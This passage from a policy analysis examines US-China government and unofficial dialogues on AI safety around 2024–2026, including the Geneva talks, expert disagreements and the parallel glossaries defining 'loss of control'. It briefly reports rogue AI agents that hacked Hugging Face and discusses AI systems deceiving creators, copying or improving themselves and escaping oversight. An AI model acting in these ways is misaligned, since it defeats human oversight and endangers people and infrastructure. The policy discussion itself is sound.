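Leaks can also put pressure on the other government. In March, Bloomberg Government's *China Irked by Last Minute Scramble to Plan Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that Beijing was frustrated by the Americans' late preparations and that the summit might cover little beyond trade. The report that China saw the AI talks as a major deliverable would have made it more awkward for Washington to arrive at the September summit without one. The Journal's report in May that Washington was waiting for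 Beijing to name a counterpart put pressure on Beijing instead.

Leaking an idea is also a low-risk way to test it. If the American companies or the Chinese government had objected loudly to having AI companies police themselves, the administration could have said it had never formally proposed this. Other leaks have more to do with rivalry inside a government. The remark that Lutnick had missed the party revealed little about China, but it showed who was losing influence in Washington.

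Some of these sources may not have been officials. Reporters describe them as "familiar with the matter" or "briefed on" the planning, which could also describe executives, consultants and members of unofficial dialogues. These people may have no reason to mislead anyone, but they may know only what a negotiator chose to tell them.

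## What participants and specialists say about the talks

Some of the Americans who took part in the Geneva talks of May 2024 have since described them under their own names, and other specialists have tried to explain the result. Almost all of them think the meeting achieved little, but they disagree about why. The reason matters for the dialogue that began in September 2026, because officials can fix poor preparation with a few weeks of work, but that will not help much if China never wanted to discuss safety.

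### Why the Geneva meeting achieved little

Judgments of the Geneva talks depend partly on what people expected from them. The day before the meeting, Watson (2024), in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, announced only that the two governments would "exchange views". A week after the meeting, RSIS wrote that the talks had not aimed at any substantive outcome. By that standard, they succeeded. But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, which the Chinese side abruptly dashed. Either the Americans hid their hopes from the press in 2024, or the hopes are now remembered as higher than they were. It is also doubtful that the delegation was large, since The Japan Times (2024) reported roughly nine officials on each side.

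In the Brookings podcast of July 2026, Ryan Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He says the two sides therefore came with different expectations about the agenda and the results, and he wants officials to align these expectations before they meet again.

Sources differ on how much the governments had prepared for the meeting. Less than three weeks beforehand, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) found that they had made little progress in defining the talks promised at Woodside. But China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentions "months of preparations". Both could be right if officials spent those months deciding whether, when and with whom to meet, and left the subject matter until last. Hass was working outside government at the time, so he is presumably relying on what others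 told him.

Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Rush Doshi has made a similar complaint about the Chinese delegation.

The official lists support only part of this. A diplomat did lead the Chinese side, but Watson also named China's science, industry, planning and cyberspace agencies. About nine officials came from six bodies, so most of these agencies can have sent only one or two people, and neither government has published their names or backgrounds. Asia Society contradicts Singer about the American side, finding that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva" and that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National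 Security Council ran the channel. The two may be using different standards, since an official who has worked on technology policy for years is a technical expert compared with most diplomats but not compared with someone who tests models for a living.

Jake Sullivan puts more weight on Chinese suspicion of American proposals. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". The four attendees said the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan adds that China was less convinced than the United States of the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, so losing control of one seemed a remote problem to the Chinese. He believes Xi and Wang Yi sincerely accepted the need for cooperation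 when they authorised the talks, but felt "considerably lower" urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

Chinese officials had some grounds for suspicion. The US government was warning the Chinese delegation about the dangers of AI while restricting China's access to the chips needed to build it. According to The Wire China, the United States tried to stay several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI, an approach that became known as the Sullivan doctrine.

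Seth Center, who led the State Department's part of the delegation, is harsher on the Chinese than Sullivan is. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), the transcript of a National Public Radio interview, he says the Americans took their mandate seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He found them courteous and professional, but thinks they chose not to take the risks seriously. He describes them as seeing an opportunity, where Sullivan describes them as fearing a trap, though either motive would have looked much the same to the Americans at the talks.

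Daniel Remler, who was also in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. A May 2024 report in the Japan Times gives his doubt some support, since it describes officials from both sides stressing a shared desire to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. That fits poorly with the attendees' later account, and with the belief, reported by Reuters without attribution, that the talks did not cover nuclear decisions. Perhaps the officials agreed on the need to prevent such disasters in their opening remarks and never returned to the subject.

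Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon, writes in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion article in Townhall, that the Geneva talks "produced nothing because there was no leverage". But the United States did have leverage, since it had controlled chip exports to China since 2022 and by most accounts the Chinese delegation badly wanted relief. The Americans declined to bargain with it. Singer says they rejected any exchange of "chips for safety" in 2024, and he thinks they were right.

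### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's own explanation is that, in both governments, the people who know how to test advanced models have little power to make decisions, while the people with power lack the specialised knowledge. It calls this the expertise-authority gap. To make and keep an agreement on frontier models, a government would need to evaluate the models, judge the security implications, weigh the effects on industry, conduct the diplomacy and get a decision from the top, and no single agency in either country can do all five.

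The American side has plenty of expertise, but it is scattered:

- **CAISI** knows most about testing frontier models, but its political standing is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In June, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluation reports.
- **The National Security Agency** has both AI expertise and influence. But it is an intelligence agency, and Asia Society does not think it a logical participant in the first meetings with China.
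- **The Department of Energy** and its nuclear security arm have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, though only for nuclear and radiological risks.
- **The Office of the National Cyber Director** has sought the lead on frontier models, but its main work is defending networks, which is only part of the problem.
- **The Treasury** has Bessent's access to the president but only a small staff.

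China's Cyberspace Administration can approve or delay a generative AI service, but it was not designed to judge whether a frontier model could help make a weapon or escape control. The Foreign Ministry depends on outside scholars, many of them at Tsinghua, for technical advice. Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory can evaluate models but not set national security priorities. Asia Society also warns that China's negotiators may not control the institutions that matter. It expects officials whom foreigners rarely meet, such as Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, to have more influence on Xi. Cai has a senior role in the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration.

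The gap explains what happened after Geneva better than it explains the meeting itself. Officials can have a useful one-day conversation without the power to license models, but they need that power to act on what they discuss. Asia Society applies the argument mainly to the channel's failure to survive the change of administration. It also treats mistrust and competition as fundamental, so it is adding a cause to the others' accounts.

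### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly all these accounts come from Americans, and most of the speakers have something at stake. A negotiator whose meeting went badly has a reason to blame the other delegation. Sullivan helped design the technology policy that China complained about. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American side with Center, now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argues for keeping and extending controls on chipmaking technology. Hass and Singer both help run unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts, so it would suit them if Geneva failed for reasons that better preparation or better-chosen people could fix.

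The gap between the two governments in 2024 may also look wider now than it did then, because Mythos and the rogue agents of 2026 have made the American worries of 2024 look prescient. In 2026 Sullivan recalled that China had found extreme risks from AI "a bit abstract". But in a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he himself found existential questions about AI "too imponderable at the moment" and preferred to concentrate on security, the economy and society, though he immediately added that he took them seriously.

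The four attendees are hard to assess because the Los Angeles Times does not identify their delegation, though their complaints suggest the American one. The same article quotes Remler by name, so he may be one of the four. No Chinese participant appears to have published a personal account. The Chinese officials may also have complained afterward that the Americans refused to discuss export controls, the subject that mattered to China.

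### What would tell the explanations apart

Hass, Singer and Sullivan all say the two delegations came to discuss different things. They leave open whether China misunderstood the American agenda or understood it and pursued its own. A few days before the talks, American officials had told reporters that they would not bargain over "technology protection policies". The Chinese delegation very likely knew this and raised export controls anyway, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Still, with better preparation, the two sides might have found a way to contain the subject, such as a separate session.

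The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is also evidence, and it fits Hass's explanation best. Six months after Geneva, the two governments agreed on a narrow point after long negotiation, although they distrusted each other as much as before and had created no new agencies. But China gave up little by agreeing, and the sentence required no one to test a model, so it is weaker evidence about what preparation could achieve on frontier AI.

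Better evidence would look something like this:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor preparation (Hass) | Messages before the meeting that show no agreed agenda | An agreed agenda that one side abandoned in the room |
| Mismatched delegations (Singer) | Full participant lists with model testers on one side and diplomats on the other | Chinese technical officials who attended and simply repeated the diplomats' points |
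| Fear of a trap (Sullivan) | Internal Chinese papers that treat American safety proposals as containment | Chinese proposals in 2024 for limits that would have bound both countries |
| A search for advantage (Center) | Instructions to use the talks to win relief on chips | Serious Chinese work on risk in sessions where chips were off the table |
| No leverage (Beall) | Chinese concessions that follow American pressure | Pressure without concessions, or concessions without pressure |
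| Expertise-authority gap (Asia Society) | Agreements that both governments want but cannot carry out | Lasting cooperation between agencies as weak as the present ones |

Most of these documents will stay secret for decades, so the new dialogue is the best available test. Its leaders have plenty of authority but no visible technical expertise. So far they have agreed to create an incident channel, but ten weeks later there is no public sign that it works. This is consistent with Asia Society's argument, though ten weeks is a short time for two large bureaucracies.

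### The case for talking

Supporters of official talks argue that some dangers come from people or machines that neither government controls. They seldom claim that the two governments can trust each other. Singer points out that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Beall, who calls himself a sceptic of broad cooperation, accepts that a threat from a Chinese company's AI also endangers Beijing. Sullivan writes that AI-powered trading could crash a market without anyone intending it.

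Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A government that suspected an attack would want to know quickly whether the other side had intended one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before such a crisis occurs.

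The AI model Mythos gave China a more selfish reason to talk. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Beijing first suspected the model was American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Beijing then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Her colleague Paul Triolo thinks Washington should at least consider letting China benefit from such models for defence.

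A more ambitious proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. It argued that the Chinese Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American company more than one from a Chinese company. The paper suggested that the Americans open with a technical briefing on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and then take questions. It also recommended that both countries publish their research on controlling AI. The United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the safer methods in their own models.

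Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders are worried about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that China's spy chief warned that week that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the paper that the warning matched private thinking in Xi's government. Remler replied that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution. This is a fair objection, because a government that fears losing control of AI can also respond by tightening its rules at home.

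Chinese companies' safety practices are less reassuring than the growth in Chinese safety research. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (Korea Times, 2026) cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of the country's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

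### Objections and replies

Many sceptics fear that China would use talks to slow American companies. The Los Angeles Times found this worry even inside Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy. Some people there think Beijing could take advantage of being behind the United States by tying up American industry just as the industry nears its goal. Center suspects that China might let Americans argue over whether their systems are safe while it sells its own models around the world.

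Whether the objection holds depends on the subject of the talks. Reporting an accident or comparing test methods need not delay anyone's next model, so industry insiders have advised the administration to seek deals on specific risks. That answer does not work for proposals to pace development, which are meant to slow it and would need verification. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants the two countries to monitor each other so that neither builds machines that improve themselves. But top American officials doubt that they could verify or enforce any agreement. On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause".

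The same fear exists in China about the United States. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state television network, CCTV, warned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology, according to The Korea Times.

A second worry is that China may offer safety measures only in exchange for looser controls on chip exports. The United States would then be loosening its controls in return for promises it cannot check. Supporters of talks mostly agree. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that half-hearted safety work done as a concession would fail, and that Americans should walk away if chips are all China wants. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, would leave export controls to the economic talks that already deal with them.

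Specialists disagree about how much China still wants relief from US chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the Beijing summit partly to Beijing's reduced urgency. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, goes further, arguing that the controls help Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and noting that China has been restricting imports of American ones. Lee describes a divided government, in which AI companies want Nvidia's chips and security officials fear dependence on them. But the advisers and strategists whom Beall met in China that spring still complained first about export controls, and Roytburg listed looser controls among Xi's main requests in September.

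Kimmel's advice is also harder to follow than it was in 2024. Bessent and He Lifeng now run both the economic talks and the AI dialogue, and they dealt with both at the same meeting in New York. Since they can already bargain over tariffs and soybean orders, they may find it natural to offer chip licences in exchange for safety promises.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to the idea, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported it. Blumenthal's worry is serious on the technical side, because a method for testing whether a model can design a pathogen may also help someone build a model that can. Singer would therefore forbid officials to share specialised biological knowledge or how they get models to reveal sensitive data. Sheehan would judge each technique by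 its effects on safety and capability. He thinks the United States should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Where the details are too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

Access to the models themselves is more difficult. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system properly without using it, according to Asia Society, and US officials easily take this as a demand for American technology. Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

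Some suspect that the talks are mostly for show. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel concedes that each government may have reasons to talk and do nothing. A dialogue fills out a thin list of summit results, makes both countries look responsible, and can delay binding rules. The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he could mean AI that is safe for its users, or Chinese technology that foreigners cannot disrupt. Kimmel answers that some risks threaten both countries despite their differences. That is a reason to try, but only a concrete result would show that the talks are not mostly for show.

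Scott Kennedy of CSIS thought in mid-September that a lack of guardrails probably suited both Trump and Xi. Kennedy also called a meeting on AI before the Washington summit "entirely unlikely", but three days later Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York.

### Whether the American lead helps

Bessent has said that the talks would not be happening if China were ahead in AI. Beall's experience is consistent with this. After his Chinese counterparts complained, they asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. Kyle Chan of Brookings also sees China becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind.

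Center thinks nearly the opposite. He told NPR that China now has several capable models of its own, which gives it confidence and is one reason its position might have changed since Geneva. Remler doubts that Beijing would seek a negotiated solution while it sees itself at a disadvantage. Kimmel compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity before it will discuss limits.

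They may be talking about different things. Fear of American models gives China a good reason to want warnings and information, but not to accept limits that would keep it in second place. So Bessent could be right about why the talks began, even if the American lead makes a larger agreement harder. The lead alone is clearly not enough, because Washington was also confident it was ahead in 2024.

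### What Chinese scholars want

Several Chinese scholars published their views around the time of the Beijing summit. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises these views and cautions that the scholars do not speak for the government.

Xiao Qian calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She prefers narrow subjects where both countries clearly share a risk, and suggests technical exchanges on evaluating models, exercises based on imagined AI accidents, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. Two of these closely resemble proposals Bessent later made for the American government, an incident channel in September and an exchange on testing in November.

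Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to forbid. His agenda also covers deepfakes, employment and the use of AI against climate change.

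Cai Cuihong of Fudan University cares most about who sets the terms. She supports mutual exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. She wants the talks to cover only high-risk subjects, so that security does not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers. She also insists that developing countries have a say. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, give the two powers a larger role, arguing that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards effective rules.

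In a post before the September talks, CCTV set out similar conditions in a sharper tone. It asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thought the first condition was a sensible starting point and the second was mostly met, since the administration had already delayed or restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open models alone.

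Chinese interest in official talks predates Mythos. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for their revival in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced the model. But people who favour engagement are the most likely to write about it for foreign readers. Jiang Tianjiao, another Fudan scholar, has described much more scepticism among Chinese specialists in security and defence.

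### Which subjects could work

Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work, to see how far they agreed. Each person rated twelve possible subjects from 1 to 5, first on the chance that official talks could make real progress and then on the subject's importance.

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable but differed over whether it could succeed. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every subject. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the highest-ranked subjects were chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

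The thirteen participants came from one diplomat's professional network and its referrals, so they cannot represent either profession, and none was a Chinese official. The difference between the groups is still believable, because former negotiators have watched many promising ideas fail, while people in unofficial dialogues spend their time with the Chinese experts most willing to talk.

### Safety in parallel

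Matt Sheehan tries to avoid most of the objections by asking very little of the two countries. Under his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each would reduce the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks would help both do this better through limited exchanges about new threats and how to test for them. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

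Sheehan thinks each side has something to offer. Frontier safety research is more established in the United States, while China has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models, apparently without slowing them much. He would not copy the Chinese system, which is also used for censorship, but he thinks Americans could learn from how it works.

The talks would also let each government see how seriously the other takes a danger. Without information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned caution and will feel pressure to do the same. An American official cannot rely on a Chinese official's claim alone that China tests for some risk, but over several meetings can often tell whether the other side has thought about the problem, which helps predict what it will do.

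What each side learns about the other depends heavily on who attends. A trade negotiator who cannot answer a question about testing might leave the impression that nobody in his country is working on it, even if a laboratory there is. A well-briefed diplomat could just as easily create the opposite impression. Learning more might also confirm one side's worst fears, if it found that the other's companies were skipping their tests. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

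## What the unofficial dialogues have published

The two governments have never published more than a few sentences at a time about their talks on AI. The unofficial dialogues have published much more, including a pair of glossaries, several statements by scientists and a long agreement on the digital economy. Some of these texts appeared before the governments said similar things, but it is harder to establish whether the governments took the ideas from them.

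| Dialogue and conveners | Start | Participants | Subject | Rounds | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security (Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS) | October 2019 | Former officials, retired officers, scholars, some company staff | Military AI, later also extreme risks | 14 by February 2026 | Parallel glossaries, progress reports |
| Dialogue that met in Thailand in May 2024 | AI on its agenda since about 2018 | Former officials and military experts | Autonomous weapons, testing, accidents | Unclear | No text known |
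| Geneva meetings | 2023 | AI company staff and Chinese experts | AI safety | More than one | No text known |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (Safe AI Forum) | October 2023 | Scientists from China and the West | Extreme risks from AI | 5 | Consensus statements |
| Digital economy (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund) | Before December 2023 | Former officials, scholars, industry | Chips, AI, wireless networks | 8 by October 2025 | Consensus agreements |
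| China-U.S. Track II Dialogue (CISS and Carnegie) | Met in April 2025 | Scholars | Relations between the two countries, including AI | Unclear | Meeting summary |
| Strategic security and stability (Grandview Institute and Inter Mediate) | Unclear | Security experts | Nuclear deterrence, including the effects of AI | 3 | Meeting summary |

The last two dialogues have published little on AI. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025) describes an online meeting about competition and cooperation on AI and about AI's spread in developing countries. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supported the other dialogue's third meeting, reports that the experts at that meeting discussed AI's impact on nuclear security and agreed that the two countries should keep talking. There are other channels, including the one that Craig Mundie co-chairs.

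### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running of these dialogues grew out of a forum in July 2019. In the Brookings Institution's public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalled that after a session on AI at the forum, Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two countries could hold talks on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said in the same webinar that both countries were investing in AI but hardly communicating about it, and that he feared each would misread the other. He also thought norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two powers before spreading to others, and hoped the same could happen with AI.

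Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, leads the American team. Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation, fund the meetings, according to Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024). China Focus's figure of twelve rounds is out of date, as Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes a fourteenth, held in Munich in February 2026 with more than 40 participants.

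The group published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole believes helped to build trust. The teams wrote memos for each other, and he thinks the most useful were about the ways AI systems fail. If a government believes that its rival doesn't know about these failures, it will expect the rival to rush ahead, and will be tempted to skip its own safeguards to keep up. A memo showing that the rival's experts understand the failures weakens the case for skipping safeguards. This can help without any change in official policy, although officials would have to hear about the memos.

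The subjects have changed. The first six terms that the teams compared, in February 2024, all concerned weapons and the machines that carry or control them. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that a year later the teams discussed more than 20 terms, including catastrophic and existential risk, and that an Anthropic executive chaired a session on ranking AI risks. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports exercises in Dubai on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. The 2026 round in Munich focused on loss of control and the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

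Participants in the webinar also disagreed about artificial general intelligence. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, did not believe that current methods would lead to it. Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely divided on the question. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American participant, thought leaders' beliefs mattered more, since a leader who believed a system had general intelligence might let it make strategic decisions.

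### Work on military AI

According to the Brookings Institution's April 2024 article, the two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that these weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of this is very general, and the word "appropriate" leaves each country to decide how much oversight is enough.

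The group's war games dealt with more specific problems. Schneider, who designed many of them, said they began as simple hypothetical cases, including one on AI and nuclear weapons. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI system made a mistake. She wrote the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and she learned from the differences which dangers worried each side most.

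Little of this work is public. *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (Tsinghua CISS, 2024) announced a comprehensive publication on the scenarios. But *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) listed only progress reports and three terminology studies as the project's output.

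The studies of terminology show how far apart the two countries can be on a military question. In the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts use the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if a supervisor could still override it. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts follow a 2022 Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it can kill, it operates without human control for the whole mission, nobody can stop it once it is active, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that humans cannot predict.

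A drone that chose its own targets but had a working off switch would be an autonomous weapon by the American definition, yet would not meet all five Chinese conditions. A ban on "unacceptable" weapons would therefore affect very few real ones, since hardly any commander would want a weapon that nobody could stop. The difference could also have affected the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen. If he told the Chinese that AI should not be "autonomous" in major military actions, they could have agreed while thinking of far fewer weapons.

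### "Loss of control" in the two glossaries

The teams decided to write two parallel glossaries and compare them, without trying to agree on a single definition for each term. Xiao says they were encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and by the interim report they had worked through 25 together. The first instalment appeared in August 2024, and the Americans added nine terms on risk and escalation in March 2025.

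They have since added only one term, "loss of control", in January 2026. Officials would probably need to understand each other's use of this term for the incident channel to work.

The American entry, a single sentence, defines loss of control as a context in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". It names some possible causes: misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend), or the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

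The Chinese entry on "loss of control" takes up a whole report, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute in Beijing. Li finds no established Chinese definition of the term for AI, so he starts from the meaning of "control", using a general dictionary and a book on military command, and treats loss of control as its absence. He then turns to China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that a future AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

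Li draws on these sources to say that control is lost if the system does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. He then describes two kinds of loss of control. In one, an AI agent departs from its planned behaviour and causes unpredictable physical harm. In the other, terrorists or extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles.

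A case that fits one definition would often not fit the other. Suppose a bank's AI system approves loans that it should refuse, and the staff notice and switch it off within minutes. This fits Li's first alternative because the system did not do what its owners intended, but it does not fit the American definition because the staff could still oversee and direct the system. Or suppose a terrorist gets an obedient model to help design a pathogen. Li counts this as a loss of control over dangerous knowledge, whereas Americans would normally call it misuse.

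If the two governments promised to report every serious "loss of control" to each other, American officials could therefore, without lying, leave out cases their Chinese counterparts expected to hear about. The rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face would probably have met both definitions, so the difference would matter most in less dramatic cases.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the acts in question. Li would replace the armed group with "the AI system". A government could then be in overall control of a military system without being in effective control of a particular strike, a distinction missing from the American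 entry.

### The meetings in Thailand and Geneva

In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, another unofficial group met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not identify the organisers and names only one participant, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The group had already worked on definitions and on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In Thailand the Americans hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI, and the group planned to turn next to the use of generative AI in chemical and biological weapons.

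A former senior US official described one of the group's exercises, in which an imaginary country's AI weapon accidentally hits an aircraft and kills another country's pilot. The participants soon recognised that in a tense relationship nobody would believe the first country's explanation unless that country had already done serious work on safety and transparency. The official called this a "big eye-opener" for the Chinese, who had preferred to discuss general principles.

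Part of the proposed standards dealt with what should happen after such an accident. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to let the other's investigators examine its weapon, so the group was looking for ways to assure each country that the other would find the cause and fix it before using the weapon again. Such assurances could be a useful addition to the official incident channel, which so far has no published rule about what follows a first call.

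The discussions were sometimes uncomfortable. The same official remembered a Chinese participant, who may have been joking, proposing a "75% safety level" and then asking whether the toll of an accident would be "one dead American."

The Financial Times reported that staff from AI companies had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. These employees know things about their companies' models that former officials do not, but they have commercial secrets to protect and cannot speak for the US government. The meetings produced no known joint text, so outsiders cannot compare what participants said with later official proposals.

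### Statements by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading researchers, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Since the Western participants come from several countries, the statements are not strictly American–Chinese agreements. They have become known by the places where the scientists met:

- **Oxford, October 2023.** The first meeting produced a joint statement with technical and policy recommendations, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement by a research centre in Berkeley. Bengio called on companies to show that their approach is safe before they train and deploy a system.
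- **Beijing, March 2024.** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Nor should one substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The remaining red lines concern cyberattacks and systems that deceive their creators.
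- **Venice, September 2024.** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks governments to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies, set up a framework in which developers give assurances of safety, and fund independent research on verifying them.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** The scientists discussed AI systems that deceive people and called for urgent international cooperation, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

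China Focus counts a fifth session, in London, but does not describe a statement from it.

The Beijing statement is the most specific because it describes things an AI system must not do, but the words "unduly" and "substantially" leave the hardest decisions open. Almost any model that can teach chemistry gives a weapons designer a little help, and the statement does not specify how much help counts as substantial. The scientists also cannot bind the companies that build the models.

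### The digital economy agreement

The National Committee's dialogue on the digital economy met in Beijing during the week of the Busan summit. Its agreement, National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), has more concrete proposals on AI than any official text so far:

- Neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
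- The governments should start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on making their methods of testing models compatible.
- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control that is protected from disputes between the governments.
- Both countries should promote red lines for AI safety at the UN and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.
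- Researchers should work together on AI for healthcare, biotechnology and green technology.

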